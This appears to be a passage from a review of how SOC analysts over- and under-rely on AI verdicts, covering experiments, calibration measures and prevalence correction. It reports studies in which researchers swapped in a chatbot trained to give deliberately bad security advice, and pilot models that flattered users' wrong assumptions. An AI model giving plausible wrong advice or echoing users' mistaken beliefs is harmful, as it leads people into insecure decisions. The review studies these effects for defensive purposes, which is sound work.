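*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 15 people set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The five tasks covered passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a model trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

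Participants were most suspicious of advice to leave the disk unencrypted or turn off the screen lock, which contradicted what they knew. They mostly accepted the suggestion to run several antivirus programs at once, because the false justification (one program might catch what another misses) matched what they already believed. If analysts notice wrong verdicts only when they seem implausible, they will miss the most dangerous ones, which are plausible.

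The overall rate of 12 in 15 probably overstates how much people trusted the chatbot. The task descriptions told participants to act "based on the advice of the AI chatbot", and participants had no internet access to check that advice. The remark that gave the paper its title sounds more like obedience to an experimenter than belief. But a junior analyst whose manager expects them to follow the AI's recommendations may be in a similar position, and analysts who rely on the AI without trusting it miss the same attacks as those who trust it.

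*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (2025) was a larger experiment with a better comparison. It tested 489 people online with generic advice on spotting phishing, accurate advice about the particular email, or advice about the email that was occasionally wrong, as an AI's might be. Advice about the particular email worked better than generic advice, but errors in it could make people less accurate. Professionals in the Microsoft trial likewise did better with correct advice and worse with incorrect advice.

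Some evidence also suggests that people question false alarms more readily. *APOLLO* (2024) tested phishing warnings written by a language model, one of which gave a credible but wrong explanation for why a legitimate email was dangerous. Participants trusted that warning least and considered the email less dangerous than the others. The paper suggests that a strained explanation can alert readers to a false positive. However, this evidence is limited to participants' ratings for one email, and the experiment did not test a matching case in which the model wrongly declared an attack safe.

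### Errors that the AI made by itself

Researchers who plant errors can control how many there are and where they fall, but these errors may be unlike those a model really makes. Some studies instead let participants use an ordinary LLM and look at what happens when it is wrong. In these studies, researchers can't control the errors and sometimes can't tell whether the AI caused them.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students who did security exercises unaided with 10 who could use any LLM. The LLM group did better on the easier exercises. For one legitimate email, 88% of its answers were correct, compared with 18% in the unaided group. The advantage disappeared on some of the hardest questions. When the right answer was to share threat intelligence with other organisations, several people in the LLM group chose a different defence. Pekaric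 and colleagues warn that fluent but wrong output can lead people to accept answers they don't understand.

This is weak evidence of automation bias. The study recorded students' answers but doesn't show what the LLM told each of them, so a wrong answer may have come from the model or the student. Some students also chose not to use the LLM on certain questions. The paper contradicts itself about one of the hard exercises, in which students matched defences to threats. According to the text, the LLM group often matched redundancy (keeping backup systems) to the wrong threats, but the chart shows everyone in the group matching it to ransomware, which the text counts as suitable.

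The chart also shows that all ten LLM users gave the same answer for redundancy, and all ten gave the same answer for decoy systems, while the unaided students spread their answers over several threats. Such agreement is harmless when the shared answer is right. But if a team's analysts all consult the same model, a colleague's second opinion may just repeat the model's answer.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people judged emails and 24 judged samples of network traffic. They worked first alone and then with an LLM, though some of the email group did the reverse. None was a professional analyst. With the LLM, people raised fewer false alarms on emails and missed fewer intrusions in the traffic. They accepted its answers more readily when the wording was definite, whether or not the answers were right, so confident wrong answers made their errors worse.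 Each person judged only three emails or two traffic samples with the LLM, so the study is more useful for suggesting how errors spread than for measuring how often they do.

In pilot sessions for their experiment, Tariq and colleagues found that overly agreeable models biased participants' decisions, so they had to instruct the models to reach conclusions independently. An analyst who asks a chatbot "this is benign, right?" may get a wrong verdict because the chatbot agrees with the analyst's own mistaken assumption.

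### Wrong verdicts in alert triage

Phishing emails are the easiest alerts to study because one email contains much of the evidence. Triaging network and login alerts takes more lookups, and the experimental evidence on it is poor.

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, built a simulated SOC in which an AI tool recommended how to handle a series of alerts, and some recommendations were deliberately misleading. Some participants were not professional analysts. The researchers describe two main patterns. Some people accepted recommendations more often and more quickly over time, and called their later decisions "obvious". Others lost trust in the tool after an early error and kept overriding it even when it was right. Both habits tended to persist once formed.

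Both patterns are plausible, and the first matches what the SOC manager in the earlier interviews feared. But Malamas and Koutras don't report how many people took part or how often they accepted the misleading recommendations, so the study can't be compared with Microsoft's. Differences in early errors also can't explain why only some participants were sceptical, because everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and the tool behaved the same way for all of them. The sceptics may have been the ones who noticed the errors, in which case skill or prior suspicion could explain both why they noticed and why they later overrode the tool.

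*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that drafts verdicts on tickets for analysts in a working SOC rather than a simulation. The draft and the analyst disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the draft verdict was malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of the seven was a clear error by the assistant. A Windows machine had contacted a public service that reports a computer's internet address, and a detection rule flagged this because password-stealing malware also uses such services. The rule's documentation linked to an example of that malware. The assistant treated the example as if it had been found on the machine, even though its draft recorded that no matching process was there.

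The analyst caught the mistake, and the paper cites this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant and didn't trust the assistant blindly. That seems fair for malicious verdicts, and it fits the Microsoft trial, but it is little evidence about benign ones. No analyst overturned a benign draft, which could mean that the assistant missed no attacks or that the analysts missed the same ones. Comparing verdicts can't distinguish the two, because an attack that both the analyst and the assistant called benign counts as agreement.

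Researchers who plant an attack know the right answer in advance. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM, while the researchers vary the LLM's reasoning, sources and confidence indicators. Chowdhury and Tanvir also found few empirical studies of how such signals affect decisions to escalate. No published experiment seems to have given working analysts network or login alerts that included attacks deliberately mislabeled as benign, and reported how many attacks they missed.

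## When analysts distrust or ignore correct AI verdicts

Analysts also reject correct verdicts. In the Microsoft trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts dismissed 12% of the attacks it had correctly labeled malicious. Distrust can't fully explain these errors, because analysts who saw no verdicts missed at least as many of the same attacks.

The analysts who questioned malicious verdicts also deferred heavily to benign ones, so under-reliance is not just the reverse of automation bias. People respond differently to an alarm than to the absence of one. False alarms make them less willing to act on alarms, while missed threats make them less willing to assume that no alarm means no threat.

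### Compliance and reliance on silence

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that compliance and reliance on silence are two separate dimensions of trust in a warning system, and developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm, while reliance on silence means holding back when it doesn't. An analyst complies by escalating an alert that the AI labels malicious, and relies on silence by closing an alert that the AI labels benign or by not searching the logs because no alert has come in.

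How readily analysts act on the AI's malicious verdicts (compliance) should depend on how often those verdicts are right, and the same applies to how readily they accept its benign verdicts (reliance). In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, 15% of the malicious verdicts were right, compared with 99.9% of the benign ones. A well-calibrated analyst would therefore look sceptical of the AI's malicious verdicts and trusting of its benign ones.

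Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether each kind of error damages only one of the two responses. They had 32 students track a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid announced all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Students with an imperfect aid knew which kind of error to expect.

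| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability (d′) on the gauge task | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a correctly announced failure | 0.91 (no announcement) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Agreement with correct alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |

Students whose aid missed failures relied less on its silence. They kept checking the gauge and tracked the target less well, but they responded to alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid. False alarms reduced compliance, mostly by slowing students down. Students whose aid gave false alarms still agreed with 93% of correct alarms, but they took four times as long as the perfect-aid group, and longer than students with no aid.

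False alarms also seemed to make students less willing to rely on the aid's silence. Before any alarm had sounded, students in the false-alarm group made about twice as many tracking errors as those with a perfect aid or none, apparently because they were watching the gauge even though their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. That seems right for the gauge task, but the students may have watched the gauge for another reason. An alarm sounded in 72 of their 80 trials, so reading the difficult gauge early was a sensible way to prepare for checking the alarm. Dixon and colleagues doubt this because the group responded slowly, but the difficult gauge could also have slowed them down.

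These students saw after every trial whether they had responded correctly. A SOC analyst usually learns that a malicious verdict was wrong by investigating it, but may never learn that a benign verdict was wrong. False alarms can therefore reduce compliance for months while the analyst sees little reason to trust benign verdicts less.

### The cry-wolf effect

The "cry wolf" effect is a weaker response to alarms after many have proved false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton measured it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995). They interrupted 138 students with alarms during a demanding task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students used probability matching, responding to about the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

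Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, because if one alarm is worth answering, so are all the others. A person who answers a random 25% of alarms when 25% are true misses three-quarters of the real emergencies.

In the earlier queue, an analyst who matched would escalate about 90 of the 585 alerts the AI called malicious. If the analyst chose them at random, only 14 would be attacks. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst's errors would be as bad as about 940 false alarms. The equivalent figure is about 600 for accepting every AI verdict and 1,000 for closing the whole queue unread.

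Real analysts don't choose at random, and the ideal analyst in that example also rejected about two-thirds of malicious verdicts. A low response rate alone therefore doesn't show a cry-wolf effect. The harm comes when analysts reject alerts because earlier ones were false, rather than judging each alert on its evidence.

In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students sorted items in a simulated production task with help from a warning indicator whose validity differed between groups. The students adjusted only partly to the indicator's validity and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when the display integrated them with the information the students were judging. An AI verdict beside an alert is in a similar position, so an analyst who has stopped believing the AI may still be influenced by it.

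The two experiments are compatible if false alarms reduce people's response without eliminating it. Competing work probably matters too. The students in the study by Bliss and colleagues had to interrupt a demanding task to answer an alarm, while participants in the impossible-travel experiment by Layman and Roden only had to review alarms. In the latter experiment, a high share of false alarms made people slower but didn't significantly reduce recall. An overloaded SOC is more like the study by Bliss and colleagues, though having 25% of alarms be true would be an improvement for many SOCs.

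### Why errors affect trust more than successes

Trust also changes from one verdict to the next. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises earlier experiments in which trust rose after automation succeeded and fell by more after it failed. The paper's aim was to retest this with more frequent failures, since the earlier experiments had used only a few.

This asymmetry can be rational. Suppose an analyst believes that an AI is right 95% of the time, based on experience equivalent to 20 verdicts. One more correct verdict should raise that estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point, while one error should lower it by about four and a half points. The drop is 19 times as large because the analyst expected an error much less than a correct verdict. Trust becomes miscalibrated only if it falls further than this or fails to recover. This seems to have happened in Malamas and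 Koutras's simulation, where some participants kept overriding the tool after an early mistake.

*In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research which found that people also judge an aid more harshly when it fails at something they can do themselves. This could be a particular problem with benign triggers. An analyst who knows that a scanner belongs to a contractor may find it absurd that the AI called its traffic an attack, and conclude that the AI is bad at recognising attacks in general, when it may only have lacked that piece of local information.

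Trust also depends on which verdicts an analyst sees. In an experiment by Iuzzolino and colleagues, people checked 25 labels from an image classifier and then worked with its output. Those who had seen only high-confidence examples later changed fewer labels and reported more trust. Analysts in a SOC often see a less favorable selection. The AI in the earlier example was correct on 95% of all alerts, but an analyst who reviewed only its malicious verdicts would find 15% of them correct. If the AI closes the easy alerts by itself, analysts may come to distrust it because they see only its hardest cases.

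### Why SOCs avoided earlier machine-learning tools

Before language models, few practitioners gave machine learning much chance to earn their trust. Only two of the 20 people surveyed by Alahmadi and colleagues used tools based on it. When the researchers asked interviewees why, they heard four reasons:

- One lead analyst expected many false alarms, because a model learns what is normal and people don't do the same thing every day.
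- The same analyst was sceptical of how vendors used machine learning in commercial products.
- An analyst serving a public body said that no organisation could certify that a model was designed correctly, so government networks could not authorise it.
- A security chief said there was no historical data from the organisation with which to train a model.

These objections come from three people, and most are reasons for not buying a tool rather than reactions to wrong verdicts. Interviewees made similar complaints about conventional detection products that raised alarms without showing the logic behind them, so some of the distrust was not about AI. They had more respect for alarms from rules they had written for their own network, which they understood and could change.

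According to *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, the practitioners studied in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink and colleagues, 2023) saw machine learning as an addition to their rules, not a replacement. They wanted few false positives, and explanations that would help them verify an alert in context. Hahn and colleagues also cite a deployed AI tool that analysts hardly used. Thurner and colleagues attribute the low adoption reported in such studies to unreliable alarms and to models that nobody could test well enough for high-security environments.

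Better models should reduce false alarms, and connecting them to an organisation's records should supply some of the missing context. The testing problem is harder to solve this way, because a SOC has few confirmed attacks to test even a capable model on. Refusing to depend on an untested model can therefore be reasonable, even if its verdicts turn out to be right.

### What analysts asked GPT-4

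Analysts have used language models readily, but seldom for verdicts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically asking what one did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% concerned code and search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious. Even among the 950 queries about commands, where that question would have been natural, only 3% asked for a judgement, and those came from seven analysts.

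Singh and colleagues interpret this as a strong preference for keeping control of decisions. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 often lacked the information needed for a useful verdict, so asking for one would have been pointless whatever the analyst thought of its abilities. Analysts used it through a browser window, it had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company policy barred them from entering confidential data. It could explain an unfamiliar PowerShell command, but it had no records showing whether an administrator ran that command every week.

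The division of labour was also sensible, since GPT-4 could provide detailed help with command syntax while the analyst had the logs and knew the customer. Use grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024, which suggests that analysts did not generally distrust the answers. However, they had volunteered for the trial, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries.

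The 4% figure also understates how often analysts received something like a verdict. When asked to explain a command, the model often inferred its purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. An analyst who accepted that interpretation was relying on the model's judgement without asking for it. Singh and colleagues recorded what analysts asked but not what they did with the answers, so the study can't measure distrust or over-reliance.

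Some evidence suggests that a single mistake does not usually destroy analysts' trust in AI. Of thirteen analysts who stopped using GPT-4 after a month or two, nine had shown no sign of frustration. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another after the model refused a request. Among six who used it occasionally for four to eight months, two continued despite apparent errors.

### What practitioners complain about on Reddit

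For opinions across many tools and workplaces, the best source is a study of online discussions. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts about language models in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all came from Reddit's main cybersecurity forum. The researchers counted positive and negative opinions on six subjects:

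| Subject | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Time and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

The reliability row doesn't mean that 95% of practitioners consider the tools unreliable, because people seldom post just to report that a tool was accurate, and those pleased with its accuracy may well have praised its capabilities instead. For example, 18 posts credited the tools with classifying alerts accurately and removing false positives. The complaints are more useful for showing what bothers people, mainly confident answers that turned out to be invented.

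Most adopters used these tools where errors were easy to check. Of the posts that described active use, 28% concerned scripts and search queries, 26% documentation, and 18% triage and incident response. Only five posts described letting a model handle whole classes of routine work by itself. This looks more like calibrated reliance than blanket distrust, since an analyst can test a script by running it.

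Some posts rejected the technology outright, but Nath and colleagues found only nine that opposed it on personal or ideological grounds. Others cited company restrictions, high prices or older automation that already did the job. When an employer blocks the tool, an analyst's failure to use it does not show distrust.

### What under-reliance costs

The extreme case is an analyst who ignores the AI completely. In the earlier example, where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, this more than doubles the total cost of errors. Partial distrust is much cheaper. Suppose an analyst treats a malicious verdict as raising the odds of an attack about fourfold instead of 18-fold, and a benign one as dividing them by about 3 instead of 9.5:

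| Weight given to the AI | Attacks caught, of 100 | Harmless alerts escalated | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 158 | about 720 |
| Half | 67 | 70 | about 400 |
| Full | 82 | 125 | about 300 |

Giving the AI half the weight it deserves preserves about three-quarters of its benefit. An analyst who is unsure how good the AI is can therefore afford some scepticism, as long as it doesn't turn into ignoring the verdicts. (As before, the calculation assumes that the analyst's errors and the AI's are unrelated.)

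Analysts lose hours when they repeat work the AI has already done. At the speeds Banstola and colleagues measured, an analyst who ran their agent and then repeated the whole investigation by hand would need more than 21 minutes per ticket, compared with 13 by hand alone. The agent therefore saves time only if analysts redo fewer than about a third of its tickets. Practitioners' reports vary widely. One Reddit post collected by Nath and colleagues described average triage time falling from about 45 minutes to less than two, while another described spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as handling incidents.

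The best-known case of an ignored alarm, which did not involve a language model, is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a newly installed $1.6 million detection product had flagged the malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Staff had also disabled a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Distrust of the new product may have contributed, but the alarm could equally have been lost among many others.

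### Whether distrust has faded

Use of AI tools has clearly grown. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, compared with two of the 20 people Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, and Crowley's figure includes people who only occasionally consult a chatbot. Among Reddit posts about adoption, the share describing active use rose from 27% between November 2023 and September 2024 to 58% over the following 11 months.

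The share of posts from people not using the tools barely changed, from 12% to 14%. Nath and colleagues take this as a sign that scepticism persisted as use increased. But the earlier share is based on three posts out of 26, so a large change in either direction could have gone undetected. Nath and colleagues also did not report whether complaints about reliability became less common over time.

There is less evidence from 2026. The Reddit posts end in September 2025, and the eSentire queries went to a model from 2023, so neither study covers how analysts respond to the much stronger models released since. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed up to April 2026 worried most about over-reliance, which suggests that they no longer see distrust as the main obstacle, but most still wanted people to verify the results.

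Outright refusal has probably become less common, but analysts still distrust particular kinds of verdict. Better models alone may not remove that distrust. Suppose the AI in the example improved until it caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless alerts instead of 5%. Half of its malicious verdicts would still be wrong, because it would flag 99 harmless alerts along with 99 attacks. An analyst who judged it by those verdicts alone would have little reason to think it was right about 99% of all alerts in the queue.

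## Confidence scores and what analysts read into them

Many tools show a percentage beside the AI verdict, which should help analysts decide which verdicts to question. "Malicious, 90%" appears to mean that nine in ten such alerts are attacks. Whether that is true depends on how the tool produced the number and how closely the alerts in the analyst's queue resemble the data used to produce it.

### Where the number comes from

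A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before writing one. If the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether something is an attack, a tool can calculate a confidence score by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" has 20%, the confidence is 75%. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) scored web requests this way with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

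Not every company reveals its models' token probabilities. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three commercial models but could get the probabilities from only one, GPT-4o. Even when the probabilities are available, training the model on human feedback may have made them less accurate, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

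Asking the model for a number is simpler. Canale had the model return a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1, the events it relied on and a short summary. The instructions did not define the confidence, yet the system closed an alert if the verdict was benign with a confidence of at least 0.7 (0.9 in one version). If the numbers were accurate probabilities, closing an alert at 0.7 would mean accepting a 30% chance of an attack. That makes sense only if a miss is at most 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, or at most nine times as bad when the threshold is 0.9.

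A tool can also run the model several times and count how often the verdicts agree. If eight runs in ten call an alert malicious, the confidence is 80%. Agreement shows that the model's answer is stable, but the model may be making the same mistake every time. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of organising an AI triage agent, one of which took the majority verdict of several independent investigations. All five missed at least 40% of attack-related alerts. The agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack when their searches returned no records, which can easily happen on every run.

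The newest option is a separate model trained to produce the confidence score. Since September 2026, several companies have offered what Kisielewicz and colleagues call decision models, which read an input once and return a probability instead of text. The best known is Jev, from TypeSafe. Cloudflare trained its model, Clef, with a penalty for inaccurate probabilities.

### Calibrated confidence and how to measure it

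Confidence is calibrated if, of the verdicts given 80% confidence, about 80% turn out to be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

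For example, take 100 verdicts in three bins:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.07, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by seven percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. Here the model is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the last.

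A low ECE does not mean the scores are useful. A model that gave every alert in the earlier queue a 1% chance of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help the analyst pick out the attacks. Researchers often also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It penalises vague scores as well as miscalibrated ones. Zero is perfect, and a model that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

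In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), confidence based on output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high expected calibration error (ECE), meaning the scores didn't closely match how often the answers were right. An analyst could use such a score to decide which verdicts to check first, but should not read it as the probability that a verdict is correct.

Calibration helps least with the verdicts that matter most, those where the AI calls an attack benign. In the earlier example, the AI called 9,415 alerts benign and was right about all but ten. If it had given each of those verdicts 99.9% confidence, its scores would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but the ten missed attacks would also have been rated 99.9% likely to be benign.

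### Measurements on security tasks

Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration in threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods, using 350 reports on hacking groups. They calculated GPT-4o's confidence in each fact it extracted by multiplying the probabilities of the fact's tokens. Without worked examples in the prompt, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.13 for attack methods to 0.28 for the codes of exploited vulnerabilities. Adding examples raised the ECE for vulnerability codes to 0.35, while further training on the task lowered it to 0.18.

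Their worst results came from a different task, in which the model had to supply facts about a group from its name and a short description. After further training, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.91 for vulnerabilities and 0.87 for attack methods. The model was extremely overconfident, but the exact figures are doubtful because the paper also gives a Brier score of 1.00 for attack methods. That score is possible only if the model was certain and wrong every time, in which case the ECE would also be about 1.

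In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write code for tasks that invite security flaws and then estimate the probability that the code was secure. All three were overconfident. Token probabilities were even less accurate, with an expected calibration error of about 0.80, probably because they measured how predictable the code was as text. A score based on 20 repeated samples had almost no error, but only because the researchers calculated it from the share of samples that passed the security tests, so a SOC would need to know the right answers to use the same method.

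The most recent comparison is on phishing. Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, gave Jev and three language models 1,500 emails, of which 49% were phishing. The results of the three studies were:

| Study and task | Model | Source of confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mezzi and colleagues, extracting facts from reports | GPT-4o | Token probabilities | 0.13 to 0.28 |
| Siddiq and colleagues, judging their own code | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Stated number | 0.25 |
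| | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Stated number | 0.41 |
| | GPT-4o mini | Stated number | 0.46 |
| Malik and colleagues, detecting phishing | Jev 1.13 | Trained scorer | 0.16 |
| | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Stated number | 0.16 |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Stated number | 0.18 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | Stated number | 0.22 |

The newer models have smaller errors, but the tasks are too different to show that calibration has improved. The phishing test was also unusual because the models received only details such as the sender, subject line, length and number of spelling errors, not the body of the email. The answer format that Malik and colleagues gave the language models included a sample confidence of 0.95, which may have influenced the confidence scores they gave.

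In general question-answering tests, which cover stronger models, calibration varies widely. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, where it averaged 98% confidence but was right about 83% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.10, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.37, which is worse than answering 50% every time. This matters for SOCs because they have a reason to use small, cheap models on large queues. There seems to be no published calibration test of the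 strongest current models on security alerts.

Trained scorers are not reliably calibrated either. Jev's expected calibration error was 0.16 on phishing, 0.08 on the web attacks that Kisielewicz and colleagues tested, 0.07 on the decisions of software agents in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) and 0.03 on one set of questions in *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026). Three rival models, OpenAI Decisions and two similar ones, were instead underconfident on the agent decisions. They averaged about 66% confidence but were right 70% to 79% of the time. Calibration therefore depends on both the model and the data, and *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) recommends validating these models on each task before automating decisions with them.

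### Correcting a score for the live queue

The most predictable difference between test data and a SOC's queue is prevalence. Researchers often test on data with about as many attacks as harmless items, as in the phishing study. In the earlier example, a score of 90% from balanced data became a probability of about 8% in a queue with 1% attacks. The correction works on odds, which are the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack:

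live odds = odds from the score × (odds of an attack in the queue / odds of an attack in the test data)

In balanced data the odds of an attack are 1 to 1, so the correction divides the odds from any score by 99 if 1% of alerts are attacks, and by 999 if 0.1% are:

| Attack score from balanced data | Probability if 1% of alerts are attacks | Probability if 0.1% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
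| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate an alert once the true probability of an attack reaches 9.1%. That threshold corresponds to an uncorrected score of about 91% when 1% of alerts are attacks, and about 99% when 0.1% are.

Correcting for the rarity of attacks raises the confidence of benign verdicts. "Benign, 90%" from a balanced test set means a 10% chance of an attack, which falls to 0.1% when attacks make up 1% of the queue. An analyst who relies on uncorrected scores will therefore trust malicious verdicts too much and benign ones too little. An analyst who has learned from experience to discount the malicious scores may look distrustful but be roughly right.

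The correction needs an estimate of live prevalence, and a SOC's own records will understate it if some alerts closed as benign were attacks. It also can't be applied directly to a confidence score in a language model's written output, because nobody knows what prevalence, if any, the score is based on. The SOC has to recalibrate those scores on its own alerts. One common method is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into the frequencies observed among alerts whose true status is known. With 1% prevalence, however, 1,000 such alerts contain only about ten attacks, which is very few for fitting a curve.

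### When the attacks or the evidence change

Correcting for prevalence assumes that both attacks and harmless activity look the same in the queue as they do in the test data. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails by training and recalibrating detectors on some families of web attack, then testing them on a family absent from that data. One detector, ModernBERT, caught at least 98% of the known attacks. But when the new family was path traversal (requests that try to reach files outside a website's folder), it rated between 37% and 60% of the attacks as less than 5% likely to be attacks. The range comes from ten training runs on the same data, so two versions of the same detector can differ widely in how often they confidently miss a new kind of attack.

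Jev and Clef rarely made such confident misses, although their undisclosed training data may have included these attacks. Jev did worse on unfamiliar harmless traffic. It gave scores above 0.5 to at least 96% of the attacks in every unseen family, but also to 92% of the harmless requests in an older, artificial data set.

Updates can change scores too. When TypeSafe released a new version of Jev, the scores for 500 fixed requests moved by an average of 0.067, and 19 of them crossed 0.5. A SOC that automatically uses the latest version could find that a score of 80% means something different than it did the week before.

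An AI agent's confidence can also be unreliable because of the information it receives. *What Can't Jev Decide?* measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Jev scored 0.83 when the mistakes were its own and 0.53 when they came from an outdated summary in its input. Seven of the 11 models tested scored worse than chance after an outdated summary. This is a concern for SOC tools in which one agent summarises the logs and another gives the verdict, because high confidence from the second agent is weak evidence that the first left nothing out.

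### A simulation of three displays

Even an accurate probability does not help if the analyst compares it with the wrong threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated this with UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labeled network traffic, and two standard classifiers. They imagined three displays and gave each one a fixed rule for what the analyst would do:

- The baseline display shows only the predicted label, and the analyst escalates at a score of 0.5 or more.
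- The "misaligned" display shows uncalibrated confidence, and the analyst escalates at 0.7 or more.
- The "aligned" display shows calibrated confidence, an uncertainty label and a recommendation. The analyst escalates at 0.09 or more, the threshold for a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Classifier | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Loss (10 × misses + false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
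| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that misaligned confidence displays significantly increase missed attacks, but their study had no human participants. They assumed that analysts would react to the display by applying a stricter threshold of 0.7. Raising a threshold can never reduce misses, so the increase partly follows from that assumption. The increase is large for only one classifier. With random forest, the misaligned display added 109 misses and slightly reduced the total loss.

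Part of the aligned display's benefit is also built into the simulation, because only its threshold matches the costs used to score all three displays. The simulation changed the calibration and the threshold together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Chowdhury and Tanvir also added a safety rule that escalates any alert between 0.45 and 0.55, but the rule never changes a decision because those alerts are already far above the 0.09 threshold.

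The simulation shows how much harm would result if analysts used 50% or 70% as the threshold for escalation when a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. Experiments with people are needed to test whether displaying a percentage leads analysts to use those thresholds.

### What people do with displayed confidence

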